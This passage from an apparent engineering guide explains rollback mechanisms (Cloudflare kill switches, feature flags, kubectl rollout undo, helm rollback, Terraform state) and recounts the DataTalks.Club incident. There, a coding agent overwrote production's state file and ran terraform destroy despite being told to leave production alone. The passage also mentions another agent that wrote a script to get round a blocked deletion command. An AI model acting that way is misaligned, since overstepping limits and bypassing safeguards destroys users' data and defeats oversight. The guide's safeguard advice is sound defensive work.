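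The testing tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. Nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before. The servers correctly skipped the second set, but a later line of code tried to read its results, which didn't exist, and raised an error. For about 25 minutes, nearly all requests failed for sites that used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and its standard firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

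Cloudflare's report confirms that the kill switch exposed a fault that had been in the code for years. The engineers had followed the written procedure, and the switch had worked several times before, but only on other types of rule. Sending the change to a few servers first would have revealed the error with little disruption, and there was no urgent reason to turn the tool off everywhere at once.

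The change that turned the tool back on reached every server in about a minute, but the decision to make it came 21 minutes after the first automatic alert. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a pair of posts about the repairs that followed, attributes some of the delay in this outage and an earlier one to security systems that kept staff from the tools they needed. The company has since set up backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 employees. A kill switch also needs backup access, since it is of little use if the outage prevents engineers from logging in.

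### Releasing settings in stages

Cloudflare now releases changes to most settings the way it already released software, in stages and with automatic rollback if a check fails. Its Snapstone system packages a configuration change, sends it to a growing share of the network and monitors the results. If the results meet the failure criteria that the responsible team set in advance, Snapstone restores the earlier configuration without waiting for a person.

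This requires versioned configuration, which saves each change as a new version and keeps the old ones available. Some settings stores, such as Kubernetes ConfigMaps, hold only the current values. As with the shop's connection limit, restoring an old version can overwrite a colleague's later change, and here that change could be to any setting in the same package.

When Cloudflare's servers cannot read a new configuration, they now also keep the last good one where possible. If there is none, they either let traffic through without the feature or block it, depending on which is less harmful for that product.

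Staged delivery makes a kill switch slower. If the shop turned `new_checkout` off for 5 percent of customers, then 25 percent, then everyone, with five minutes between steps, it would overcharge about 102 more customers. If it turned the flag off for everyone immediately, it would overcharge about two. A team needs the fast route for emergencies like this one, but it should test each switch that might use it in advance. Routine changes, like turning off Cloudflare's testing tool, can go out in stages.

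### Flags that an agent can change

Cloudflare promotes its feature flag service, Flagship, as a way to let agents release software. An agent deploys its code with the flag off, turns the flag on for itself or a small test group, and watches the results. It then raises the percentage of users who get the new code or turns the flag off again. People set the limits but don't have to approve each step. Flagship has been in public beta since May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Flagship now in public beta* (2026).

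The launch post is partly an advertisement and gives no results from agents working this way. It argues that "the flag makes it safe to move fast", but that is true, at most, for the code inside the flag. Of the shop agent's four changes, only the new checkout could go behind a flag. The renamed column, the higher connection limit and the rotated key would affect everyone immediately, whether the flag was on or off.

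The agent also needs permission to change flags, and that permission can be broad. If its credentials cover the shop's whole flag service, it can release another team's unfinished feature or turn off a fraud check. The shop could let it change only the flags it created, and only for up to a fixed percentage of customers. Letting the agent turn off any flag could also be risky, since Google's outage in May 2025 and Cloudflare's in December both started with turning something off. A better rule would let it turn off a flag only where the team has recently tested the "off" position.

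Cloudflare's service records who changed each flag and what they changed. This helps identify an agent's changes only if the agent has its own account, because otherwise the record lists the engineer whose credentials the agent used.

If agents put every change behind a flag, there are soon too many combinations to test. Ten on/off flags have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. But a team with ten flags can test the live combination and the ten that differ from it by one flag. Those 11 tests cover the most likely emergency actions. In Cloudflare's case, using a test server with the affected setup to try the kill switch on that one rule would have been enough to reveal the problem.

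Flags can also mislead an agent about which code customers are using. In *When Relevant Code Is Wrong*, Assunção and Periyathambi (2026) tested how well different search methods chose the code and documents an agent should follow for six tasks. They built a small example system with separate US, European and Asia-Pacific deployments. The US had moved to a new interface, while Europe had moved and then rolled back. An ordinary text search returned 16 items that didn't apply to the relevant deployment. Preferring recent items cut this to six but lost more than half of the items that did apply. For the European rollback, all four items kept by this second method were wrong.

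Their own method, which checks each item against the flag settings, made no mistakes. As they acknowledge, this was expected, because the correct answers came from the same rules the method uses. They also didn't test whether agents wrote better code as a result. Still, the European case shows why an agent shouldn't assume that the newest code is live. After the shop turns `new_checkout` off, an agent asked to correct a delivery price might edit the new checkout and report success while every customer is still using the old one.

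### Removing old flags

Knight's old code was dangerous because it was still on the servers nine years after the company stopped using it. DoorDash had more than 56,000 flags in 2026 and was adding about 2,300 a month. It considered 1,659 stale, mainly meaning that the code still referred to them but nobody had changed them for 90 days. An unused kill switch can fit that description, so a rule like this needs exceptions, and DoorDash keeps an exclusion list.

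*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how a company used agents to remove feature flags. Its engineers estimated that removing one flag by hand takes one to two hours. One agent looks up the flag's live setting and proposes which behaviour to keep. After an engineer confirms the choice, another agent removes the flag and the unused code, runs the tests and submits the change for review.

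Engineers accepted 31 of the 50 removals as submitted and 14 after small corrections. In the other five, the agent missed some of the unused code and an engineer finished the work. The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79, so clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000 at that rate. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs from the changes, but they tried each flag only once and don't say how long they watched the code afterwards.

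Before removing a flag, an agent needs to check its live setting, which may differ from the default in the code. If the shop's default for `new_checkout` is "off" but the flag has been on for everyone since spring, an agent that reads only the code could delete the checkout customers are using. Removing the flag also removes the shop's kill switch, so returning to the old checkout later requires a deployment.

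The order of removal matters too. A program that looks up a deleted flag gets the default value, according to Cloudflare's *evaluation reasons*. An agent that deletes the flag from the service before removing it from the code could therefore switch every customer to the old checkout without causing an error. A rollback can have the same effect even if the shop removed the flag in the right order, because last month's version of the code will still look up `new_checkout` and get "off".

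## Kubernetes rollout undo and Helm rollback

Turning off a flag leaves version 2 running. To put version 1 back on Kubernetes, the shop's team can use `kubectl rollout undo`, from Kubernetes' own command-line tool, or `helm rollback`, from the Kubernetes package manager Helm. The two commands restore different things. In this section, we assume that both versions of the shop can read the renamed column, so the rename doesn't complicate the rollback.

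### The objects involved

Kubernetes represents everything it manages as an object of some type. These are the types that matter for a rollback:

- A Pod is one running copy of the application, made of one or more containers that start and stop together. The shop has 20 Pods with one container each.
- A ReplicaSet keeps a set number of identical Pods running.
- A Deployment manages ReplicaSets and moves the application from one version to the next. It contains a Pod template, which lists the image, memory limits and other settings for each Pod.
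- A ConfigMap holds settings that the application reads, such as the delivery price.
- A Secret does the same for passwords and keys.
- A persistent volume is storage that outlives the Pods using it. A Pod gets one through a volume claim, which is a request for storage.

### How a Deployment stores and restores revisions

When someone changes the Pod template, the Deployment creates a second ReplicaSet for the new template, then adds Pods to it while removing Pods from the old one. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, by default it keeps at least 75 percent of the normal number of Pods running and creates at most 125 percent, so the shop would have between 15 and 25. The old ReplicaSet ends up with no Pods, but Kubernetes keeps it because it contains the old template. Each stored template is a numbered revision.

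`kubectl rollout undo` copies the previous revision's template back into the Deployment, and Kubernetes replaces the Pods in the same gradual way. If a new Pod takes 30 seconds to become ready, replacing the shop's 20 Pods takes two rounds, or about a minute. The faulty checkout overcharges roughly eight more customers in that time, compared with two when the shop uses the feature flag instead.

A Kubernetes rollout undo restores only the Pod template. If the agent also cut the number of Pods from 20 to 10, the undo leaves it at 10. The template contains the image's name but not the image itself, so if someone has since reused that name for another build, the undo can start the wrong build. If someone has deleted the old image, the new Pods may not start.

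Kubernetes never undoes a rollout by itself. If a rollout makes no progress for ten minutes, Kubernetes only marks it as stalled. The undo command prints "rolled back" once it has changed the template, before the Pods have changed. An agent should therefore follow it with `kubectl rollout status`, which waits for the Pods and returns an error if the rollout has stalled.

### Returning to the wrong revision

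Undoing a rollout gives the restored template a new revision number. In Kubernetes' example, a Deployment is at revision 3 and the undo restores revision 2, which becomes revision 4. A second undo would then restore revision 3, the faulty version. An agent could easily cause this by retrying a command that timed out but had succeeded. Naming the target with `--to-revision=2` is safer, because revision 2 no longer exists after the first undo and a retry fails.

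Every change to the template creates a revision. If the agent changes the image with one command and then the memory limit with another, a single undo reverses only the memory change. The agent can avoid this by pausing the Deployment, making both changes and resuming it, which produces one revision. But Kubernetes can't undo a paused Deployment, so if an agent pauses one and abandons the task, whoever fixes it has to resume it first.

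The rollout history lists revision numbers, with a reason for each change only if someone recorded it. *Kubernetes deployment rollback with kubectl rollout undo* advises checking which image a revision contains before returning to it, especially after several rollouts in a short time. Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout undo* lists a dry-run option for the command, which an agent could use to show an engineer its plan.

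Version 1 may also no longer be in the history. One passage in the Deployment documentation says that Kubernetes keeps every revision by default, but the description of the setting gives a limit of ten old ReplicaSets. Under that limit, an agent that ships a new attempted repair every minute would remove version 1 from the history after 11 releases. Kubernetes removes old revisions only after a rollout completes, so attempts that never start properly don't cause any to be removed. Version 2 starts normally even though it overcharges people, so its rollout would complete and Kubernetes could then remove old revisions.

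A history limit of zero makes an undo impossible. A higher limit seems sensible wherever agents deploy, and it uses little storage because an old ReplicaSet is only a small record in the cluster's database. If version 1 is gone from the history, the team can still deploy it again from its own files.

### The old image with the new settings

Suppose version 1 reads the delivery price in dollars from a ConfigMap named `shop-config`, where the value is 5. The agent writes version 2 to work in cents. It changes the value to 500, keeps the ConfigMap's name and ships the new image. After complaints about double charges, the agent runs `kubectl rollout undo`.

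The rollback restores version 1's image and a template that refers to `shop-config`. Because `shop-config` now contains the edited settings, version 1 treats 500 as dollars and charges every customer $500 for delivery. The Pods start and pass their health checks, and Kubernetes reports that the rollout succeeded.

Editing a ConfigMap can also have a delayed effect. Many applications read their settings only when they start, and Helm's *Chart Development Tips and Tricks* warns that they keep running with the old ones until something restarts them. If the agent had edited `shop-config` and never shipped version 2, the shop might have worked normally for days, until Kubernetes replaced a few Pods for an unrelated reason. Those Pods would then have charged $500 while the others charged $5.

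Helm's guide recommends adding a checksum of the ConfigMap to the Pod template, so that any edit made through Helm triggers a rollout. This removes the delay but doesn't make `kubectl rollout undo` safe, because the undo would restore the old checksum in the template and leave 500 in `shop-config`.

A better fix is to put a hash of the contents, a short code computed from them, in the ConfigMap's name. Agilicus' *Helm, Kubernetes, and the immutable configMap… a design pattern* shows how to do this in Helm. For example, `shop-config-3fa2` might contain the price of 5 and `shop-config-9c41` the price of 500. Changing the price then changes the name in the Pod template, which creates a revision. An undo restores the old name and therefore the old price.

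This works only while the old ConfigMap exists. Helm deletes objects that the new version of a package no longer contains, so it would remove `shop-config-3fa2` during the upgrade. A later `kubectl rollout undo` would then start Pods that fail because the ConfigMap is missing, while most of version 2's Pods kept overcharging. Helm's `helm.sh/resource-policy: keep` annotation prevents the deletion, but someone then has to delete old ConfigMaps by hand.

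Kubernetes also rejects any edit to the contents of a ConfigMap marked as immutable. An agent whose edit is rejected could still delete the ConfigMap and create another with the same name, which brings the problem back. Denying the agent permission to delete ConfigMaps prevents this.

Secrets have the same mismatch, but restoring the old contents is not always right. If the agent changed the database password and updated the Secret to match, restoring the old Secret would lock the shop out of its database.

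### StatefulSets that stay stuck

A Deployment's Pods are interchangeable, but databases and search engines often need Pods with fixed names and their own storage. Kubernetes provides these through another type of object, the StatefulSet. Suppose the shop runs its product search on five such Pods, `search-0` to `search-4`.

Kubernetes updates a StatefulSet one Pod at a time, from the highest number to the lowest, and waits for each Pod to become ready before updating the next. If an agent mistypes the image name while updating a five-Pod StatefulSet named `search`, `search-4` cannot start and the other four Pods stay on the old version. Running `kubectl rollout undo` corrects the template, but Kubernetes keeps waiting for the broken `search-4` to become ready before replacing it, which never happens. The Kubernetes documentation page *StatefulSets* lists this as a known issue. Someone has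 to delete the broken Pod, and Kubernetes then creates a new one from the corrected template.

Updating the Pods in parallel doesn't solve this. Kubernetes' *KEP-3541* (2022), which proposes a fix, explains that the broken Pods then stop blocking the others but still don't get replaced. It cites several complaints from users whose automated deployments needed manual repair.

The proposed fix is a strategy called Recreate, which deletes all the old Pods, waits until they are gone and then creates new ones. Kubernetes 1.37 introduced it as an early test feature that administrators have to switch on (Kubernetes, 2026). With Recreate, every update would take the shop's search offline for a while, so it suits test systems better than production. Switching to Recreate doesn't start a rollout, so an agent using it to free a stuck Pod must also change the template or force a restart.

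For the shop, deleting one Pod is the smaller repair, and the Pod's volume survives. Deleting the whole StatefulSet also keeps the volumes by default, but a team can set Kubernetes to delete the volume claims with it. An agent that has just learned to fix a stuck rollout by deleting things should have permission to delete Pods, but not StatefulSets or volume claims.

Undoing a rollout doesn't change the data on the volumes, so a search engine returned to its old version may be unable to read data the new version saved. Kubernetes' documentation tells users not to treat revisions as backups.

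### Helm's record of each release

Helm installs an application from a chart, which is a package of templates for Deployments, ConfigMaps and other objects. It fills in the templates with the team's settings and sends the resulting object descriptions, called manifests, to the cluster. The installed application is called a release. Each install, upgrade or rollback creates a new revision of the release, and Helm saves each revision with all of its manifests.

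A Helm revision therefore covers the ConfigMap as well as the Deployment. If the agent made both changes through Helm, and revision 4 was the last good one, `helm rollback shop 4` restores both the price of 5 and version 1. This is a strong reason to prefer `helm rollback` to `kubectl rollout undo` for any application that Helm installed.

Helm keeps ten revisions by default, according to its reference for `helm rollback`. Without a revision number, `helm rollback` returns to the previous revision, so running it twice brings back the faulty version, as with `kubectl rollout undo`. If the agent specifies revision 4, it can safely repeat the command because Helm keeps that revision under its original number.

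Helm stores these records in the cluster as Secrets, which can hold at most 1 MB each (Giant Swarm, *Handle CRD installation and updates with Helm 3*). An agent that deletes the shop's namespace, the part of the cluster that contains its objects, therefore deletes both the application and its rollback history.

### How Helm works out what to change

Helm 2 compared only stored manifests. In an example from Helm's documentation, a chart specifies three Pods, a developer accidentally scales the application to zero, and a colleague runs `helm rollback`. Both stored manifests specify three Pods, so Helm 2 finds no difference and the site stays down.

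During a rollback, Helm 3 compares the current revision's manifest, the live object and the target revision's manifest. If the live object has zero replicas and the target manifest specifies three, Helm restores the three Pods. It keeps additions to the live object that are in neither manifest, such as a monitoring container that another program inserted.

The same method can overwrite a deliberate change. Suppose the shop's chart specifies 20 Pods and a colleague has scaled the application to 40 for a sale. `helm rollback` returns it to 20 during the sale, whereas `kubectl rollout undo` keeps it at 40.

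### What changed in Helm 4

Helm 4, released in November 2025, can leave this comparison to the cluster, using a Kubernetes feature called server-side apply. The cluster records which program manages each field of an object and reports a conflict if another program tries to change that field's value. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains that such a change "might undo another collaborator's changes".

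*Utilize Server Side Apply for installs/upgrades* (Jenkins, 2023) sets out how Helm should use this. If a rollback meets a conflict, Helm reports an error unless the user has added `--force-conflicts`, which overwrites the other program's value. In the shop's case, the colleague's 40 Pods would survive and the agent would get an error. This is good protection against the accidental overwriting that Burgess and Couch describe, but an agent trying to finish its task may add the flag. The shop could require an engineer's approval to use it.

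In practice the error doesn't always appear. *forwardport* (Garcia, 2026) describes a fault in Fleet, a tool that uses Helm rollbacks to reverse manual changes. After Fleet moved to Helm 4, its rollbacks left manual changes that belonged to another manager in place without reporting an error. Some of these may have been additions that weren't in the chart, which cause no conflict. Garcia fixed the fault by making every rollback use the older three-way comparison.

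The method a rollback uses depends on which Helm version installed the release, as well as which version runs the command. Helm 4 uses server-side apply for new releases but by default keeps the older method for releases that Helm 3 installed, according to Helm's notice about the end of Helm 3. Many clusters will have both kinds of release for some time, since Helm 3 gets security fixes until 10 February 2027. The same command could reset the number of Pods in one release and leave it alone in another. An agent can choose the older method with `--server-side=false`, but should read the live values after the rollback whichever method it uses.

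Helm 4's rollback also waits only for hooks by default, so it can report success before the Pods are ready, unless `--wait` is added. With `--rollback-on-failure`, Helm can start a rollback automatically after a failed upgrade, but Jenkins describes rollbacks as "best effort", and the automatic rollback can also fail.

### What Helm leaves alone or gets wrong

Charts can include hooks, which are jobs that Helm runs at set points, such as just before an upgrade. If a hook renamed the shop's column, `helm rollback` doesn't rename it back. Helm's *Chart Hooks* says that Helm doesn't track what a hook creates as part of the release. A chart can define a hook for rollbacks, but Helm uses the one from the revision it is restoring. So if a job that reverses the rename first appeared in version 2's chart, a rollback to version 1 won't run it.

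Custom resource definitions, or CRDs, add new types of object to Kubernetes. The shop might define a type called `DeliveryZone` and create one object for each area it serves. According to Helm's *custom resource definitions*, written for Helm 3, Helm installs the CRDs in a chart's `crds` directory but doesn't upgrade or delete them, because doing so could lose data. After a rollback, version 1 has to work with whatever definition is in the cluster.

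Some charts put CRDs in their ordinary templates instead, which lets Helm change them. A rollback then restores the older definition, and objects lose any fields defined only in the newer one the next time a program saves them. *crd management*, a guide to a Kubernetes controller from the software company Temporal, recommends searching for objects that use the newer fields before rolling back.

A Helm rollback doesn't change the data on existing volumes, but it deletes objects that only the newer release contained, which can include storage. Suppose version 2's chart added a volume claim for customers' photos of returned goods. Version 1's manifests don't include the claim, so the rollback deletes it, and with common storage settings this deletes the photos too. The `keep` annotation prevents this if the chart had it before the rollback.

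Helm also ignores objects that are not in any manifest. If the agent used kubectl to create a scheduled job that retries failed payments, the job keeps running after the rollback, now alongside version 1. To remove it, the agent would need its own record of what it created, like the undo stack in the research system STRATUS.

If an engineer runs `kubectl rollout undo` on a Deployment that Helm installed, Helm still lists version 2 as current. The next `helm upgrade` from the same chart, even one that changes only a memory limit, restores version 2. Plural's *kubectl rollout undo deployment* warns that a GitOps controller, which keeps a cluster in line with files in a Git repository, can also reapply the faulty version.

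The table compares the two commands when the team uses each to return from version 2 to version 1.

| What the agent changed | `kubectl rollout undo` | `helm rollback` |
|---|---|---|
| Image and other Pod template settings | Reverted | Reverted |
| Number of Pods | Unchanged | Reverted if the chart sets it; Helm 4 may report a conflict or leave it |
| ConfigMap or Secret edited under the same name | Unchanged | Reverted if it belongs to the chart |
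| ConfigMap replaced by one with a new name | Reverted if the old one still exists; otherwise new Pods fail to start | Reverted; Helm recreates the old one if necessary |
| CRD in the chart's `crds` directory | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| CRD among the chart's templates | Unchanged | Reverted; data in newer fields may be lost |
| Database changes made by a completed hook | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Data on a volume that both versions use | Unchanged | Unchanged |
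| Volume claim that only version 2's chart contains | Unchanged | Deleted; its data may be lost |
| Objects created outside the chart | Unchanged | Unchanged |

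## Terraform state files and the DataTalks.Club deletion

Helm stores its record of each release in the cluster, next to the application. Terraform by default stores its record, the state file, as an ordinary file on the computer where it runs. People and programs can lose, copy or overwrite this file, and Terraform's next command will act on whatever it then contains. In February 2026 an agent deleted a live course platform because the wrong state file was in its working folder.

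### Three records of one database

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three records of cloud infrastructure: the configuration, the state file and the cloud provider's own record of each resource.

If the shop rents its database from AWS, its configuration, meaning its Terraform code, might contain this block:

```
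resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  identifier     = "shop-orders"
  engine         = "postgres"
  instance_class = "db.m6g.large"
}
```

The label `orders` exists only inside Terraform. The state file connects it to a real database. Shortened, the file looks like this:

```
{
  "serial": 41,
  "lineage": "1c7e0b52-...",
  "resources": [{
    "type": "aws_db_instance",
    "name": "orders",
    "instances": [{
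      "attributes": {
        "id": "db-K7Q2XW5RM3",
        "identifier": "shop-orders"
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

The `id` is a permanent code that AWS assigns when it creates the database. AWS also holds the third record, the database's current settings. It stores settings separately for each resource, so Terraform has no central list to compare with the code.

Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and identified resources by tags, but HashiCorp found that many resources don't support tags. The state file also records the dependencies between resources. Terraform needs these to delete resources in a workable order after someone has removed them from the code.

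Each real resource should have only one entry. If two labels pointed to the shop's database, removing one from the code would delete the database even though the other label was still there. A forgotten copy of a state file is similarly risky because Terraform can use either copy to delete the same resources.

### Refresh, plan, apply and destroy

A normal Terraform run has three steps, which HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes:

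1. Refresh: Terraform looks up each resource listed in the state file and updates the file with its current settings.
2. Plan: Terraform compares the configuration with the refreshed state and lists the changes that would make the resources match the code.
3. Apply: Terraform makes those changes through the provider's API and records the results in the state file.

The plan for each resource depends on where it appears.

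| In the configuration | In the state file | What Terraform plans |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep it, or change it to match the code |
| Yes | No | Create it |
| No | Yes | Destroy it |
| No | No | Nothing, because Terraform can't see it |

When a database is missing from the state file, Terraform plans either to create it or to do nothing, even if the database already exists and holds millions of orders.

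`terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file, whether or not the code still defines it. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends it mainly for removing temporary development systems. Terraform first lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes". The prompt shown in HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* includes the warning "There is no undo". The `-auto-approve` option skips the confirmation.

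A team can also save a plan to a file and pass that file to `terraform apply`, which then makes only the changes in the plan. This suits agents well because an engineer can approve a specific list of changes. For a deletion, `terraform plan -destroy` lists what would be deleted without deleting anything.

### When the state file is missing, old or from another project

If the shop's agent copies the Terraform code to a new laptop without the state file, refresh has nothing to look up, so Terraform plans to create everything in the code again, including the network and the database. AWS would reject another database named `shop-orders`, but it allows duplicates of many other resources, so applying the plan would create a partial copy of the shop's infrastructure.

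An old state file causes a smaller version of the same problem. Refresh corrects the settings of resources listed in the file, but it doesn't add resources that Terraform created after someone made the copy. Terraform will try to create those again unless an engineer first imports them by linking each existing resource to its label. Restoring an old state file therefore changes which resources Terraform tracks, but it doesn't roll back the resources themselves.

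A state file from another project is the most dangerous kind to use. Its resource labels don't match the code, so an ordinary plan would propose creating everything in this project and destroying everything in the other one. `terraform destroy` would destroy the other project's resources without creating any in this one.

Misconfigured credentials can also make every resource look deleted to Terraform. HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* warns that, in this case, the older `terraform refresh` command removes all of them from the state file without asking for confirmation. The real resources survive, but the next plan would create duplicates.

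### Serial numbers, lineage and remote state

Terraform gives each new state a permanent ID, called its lineage, and raises the state's serial number when it saves a changed version. According to an answer to coolbreeze's question *Importance of 'lineage' in Terraform state file* on HashiCorp's forum, the lineage distinguishes versions of the same state, which share a lineage, from unrelated states.

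Terraform checks both values when someone uploads a state file with `terraform state push`. It refuses the upload if the lineage differs or the destination has a higher serial number, according to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*. For example, a file with serial number 10 can't replace one with serial number 11. If the serial numbers match, Terraform accepts the upload only if the files are equivalent, according to another forum answer in *Terraform state push*. The `-force` option turns these checks off.

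These checks help only when Terraform itself moves the file. If an agent unzips an archive over the local `terraform.tfstate`, no comparison takes place.

HashiCorp recommends remote state, which means keeping the state file in shared storage such as AWS's S3. Every computer with the project's configuration then uses the same state, and Terraform treats any copy on a laptop as temporary. HashiCorp also strongly recommends turning on S3 versioning so that a team can recover an earlier state file after a mistake.

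Remote storage can also lock the state so that two runs can't write to it at once. HashiCorp's *State Locking* says that Terraform stops if it can't get the lock. AWS's *Backend best practices* notes that S3's own locking has been available since Terraform 1.10, but it is off unless the team sets `use_lockfile`. A failed run can leave a lock behind, which `terraform force-unlock` removes. HashiCorp advises people to remove only their own locks. An agent might mistake the lock on a colleague's unfinished run for one left by a failed run, so the team should let only engineers use that command.

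Locking would not have helped in February 2026, because only one run was active at a time. It was using the wrong state.

### How the agent deleted the platform

Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform and founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses in data engineering and machine learning have attracted more than 100,000 people. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes losing the platform that held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

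On the evening of 26 February, he was moving a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He wanted the new site to share the course platform's private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so he added it to the platform's Terraform project, overruling the agent's advice to keep the two separate.

At about 10 pm the agent ran `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` on Grigorev's new laptop. He thought the state file was in S3, but it was on his old computer. With no state to read, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. Grigorev recalls in a later Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the plan had about a hundred resources when he had expected five or six. He had turned off the agent's requests for permission, so it began to apply the plan while he was still taking this in. He stopped the run, but Terraform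 had already created some duplicate resources.

Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, show him the list and delete only those, leaving production alone. Meanwhile, he zipped the Terraform folder on the old computer, including production's state file, and copied the archive to the laptop. Thinking the cleanup was finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that production's state file had replaced the one for the duplicates.

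The agent was still deleting resources. When it could not remove some of them, it proposed `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created them and that this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let the agent run the command. By about 11 pm, the platform's database, network, container cluster and load balancers were gone, along with the bastion host, the server he used to get into the private network.

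### The missing snapshots

Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 am. The event log listed the latest backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it.

By default, deleting a database on AWS's managed service also deletes its automated backups, as AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* explains. Manual snapshots survive. AWS also takes a final snapshot unless the request skips it. Grigorev doesn't mention this setting, but AWS support told him the request had specified deleting everything, so his configuration presumably skipped the final snapshot. HashiCorp's own tutorial, *Manage AWS RDS instances*, also skips it.

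Other engineers had seen the danger in the default setting for automated backups. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* proposes changing the setting so that the company could still restore a database that Terraform deleted by mistake.

Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10 percent to his bill, and got a reply within 40 minutes. AWS had found a snapshot that he could not see in his account. After a call of up to an hour, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team, and the snapshot appeared about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev used it to rebuild the database, including the `courses_answer` table, which held 1,943,200 rows. He doesn't say whether any submissions from the hours before the deletion were missing.

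He was lucky, though such a recovery is sometimes possible. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* tells customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". The same page says customers can't recover deleted automated backups, so they can't count on getting their data back.

### The right command with the wrong file

`terraform destroy` deleted the resources listed in the state file, as its documentation describes. Grigorev and the agent both acted as if the file listed only the duplicates, which had been true until the agent unpacked the archive. An hour earlier, the command would probably have done what they wanted, because Terraform records each resource as it creates it. The state file from the archive listed production and none of the duplicates, so the command would not have removed any duplicates that the agent hadn't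 already deleted.

The agent's reasoning that Terraform had created the resources didn't expose the mistake, because Terraform had created both the duplicates and the production platform. Running `terraform plan -destroy` would have revealed it by listing the course database among the resources to be destroyed. Grigorev had spotted the earlier mistake from a similar list, though too late to stop the first resources from being created.

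*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the archive, the agent's decision to unpack it over the current state file, and permission to run `destroy` without a check.

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault because he had relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude, since he saw the command and didn't stop it. He also said that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`.

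That last remark suggests that the agent also made an error. Grigorev had given it the archive for comparison and told it to leave production alone. The agent went beyond the first instruction when it overwrote the state file, and it broke the second when it ran `destroy` without reading the new file. Grigorev is right to accept responsibility for the permissions, but a careful engineer in the agent's place would have checked. The details depend on his recollection, and Anthropic had not commented when Nolan's article appeared.

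### Which safeguards would have been enough

Grigorev has since added several safeguards and decided against others. In the table, each one is assessed as if it alone had been in place before 26 February. The last column shows whether he could have recovered the data without AWS's hidden snapshot.

| Safeguard | Would the platform have stayed up? | Would he have kept the data? |
|---|---|---|
| State file in S3 | Probably | Probably |
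| Separate Terraform project for the new site | Probably | Probably |
| Grigorev reads every plan and runs the commands himself | Yes, if he noticed the database on the list | Yes, on the same condition |
| Deletion protection in Terraform and AWS | Probably | Yes, unless someone switched it off |
| Nightly backup in S3, outside Terraform | No | Yes, except the latest submissions |
| Nightly test restore | No | Yes, if Terraform didn't manage the restored copy |
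| Separate AWS account that the agent's login can't leave | Yes | Yes |

With the state in S3, the first plan on the new laptop would have listed the handful of resources Grigorev expected. He would have had no duplicates to clean up and no reason to fetch the archive. If he had fetched it anyway, Terraform would have ignored the state file inside. But remote state doesn't make `terraform destroy` safer in general. Grigorev kept development and production in one state, so running the command for some other reason would still have deleted both, from any computer with the right login.

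The agent originally advised him to use a separate Terraform project, and he now does. With that setup, running `terraform destroy` in the new site's folder would have removed only the new site. It needn't have cost more, because one Terraform project can look up another's network without managing it, so the two sites could have shared a network while keeping separate state files.

The agent no longer runs Terraform commands. It can help prepare a change, but Grigorev reads the plan and carries it out. This works only if he reads carefully, and he admitted to Rootly that he is still overconfident about Terraform. Reviewing every plan also becomes less practical if an agent produces dozens a day.

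The new backups would have made the night much less frightening, but they would not have kept the platform online. The deletion came about 21 hours after the 2 am backup, so that backup would have been missing up to 21 hours of submissions.

At about 3 am, a scheduled program tests that night's backup by building a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The program counts the rows in one table to confirm that the database works, then stops the database so that Grigorev pays only for storage. It also deletes the previous day's copy. The test shows that a backup is usable while the original database exists. It wouldn't have revealed that the backups would disappear with the original, but Grigorev could have used the restored copy to recover.

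Grigorev considers isolation stronger protection than blocking particular commands. He told Rootly about a post in which another coding agent, blocked from using a deletion command, wrote a Python script that did the same thing. His own agent could delete resources through either Terraform or AWS's command-line tool, so a ban on `terraform destroy` would still have let it delete them through the AWS tool. If its login had covered only an account for the new site, no command it ran could have deleted the platform, even after it unpacked the production state file.

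He kept a single account because he decided that separate accounts were too much work for one person. That may be reasonable for a course platform that can be offline for a day, now that its backups are independent. The shop would lose 172,800 orders in a day offline, so it should give the agent a separate account.

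## Reverting infrastructure by applying an older configuration

Terraform has no undo command, so Grigorev could not reverse `terraform destroy` after running it. HashiCorp advises users to reverse a change by applying an earlier version of the code. Sometimes this restores the old setup exactly, but in other cases it deletes data, and the plan is usually the only warning.

### Why there is no undo command

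A database can undo a half-finished group of changes because it treats them as a transaction, which either completes or has no effect. Cloud providers have no equivalent for resources. On AWS, for example, creating a network and creating a subnet inside it take separate calls, and Encore, which sells a cloud development platform, notes that AWS has no all-or-nothing request for several resources. If a run fails after creating two of five resources, Terraform could delete those two, but Encore argues that this is often worse than leaving them. An empty network does no harm, and the next attempt can build on it.

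### An old state file changes only the record

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, keeps earlier versions of the state file and lets users roll back to one. According to HashiCorp's *Manage workspace state*, the service copies the chosen version and makes the copy current. The cloud resources stay as they are. The deployment-software company Harness has a similar feature, and its *Roll back workspace state* warns that the feature "does not modify infrastructure". If a team keeps its state in its own S3 storage, the Harness feature changes only the copy that Harness displays, not the state Terraform uses.

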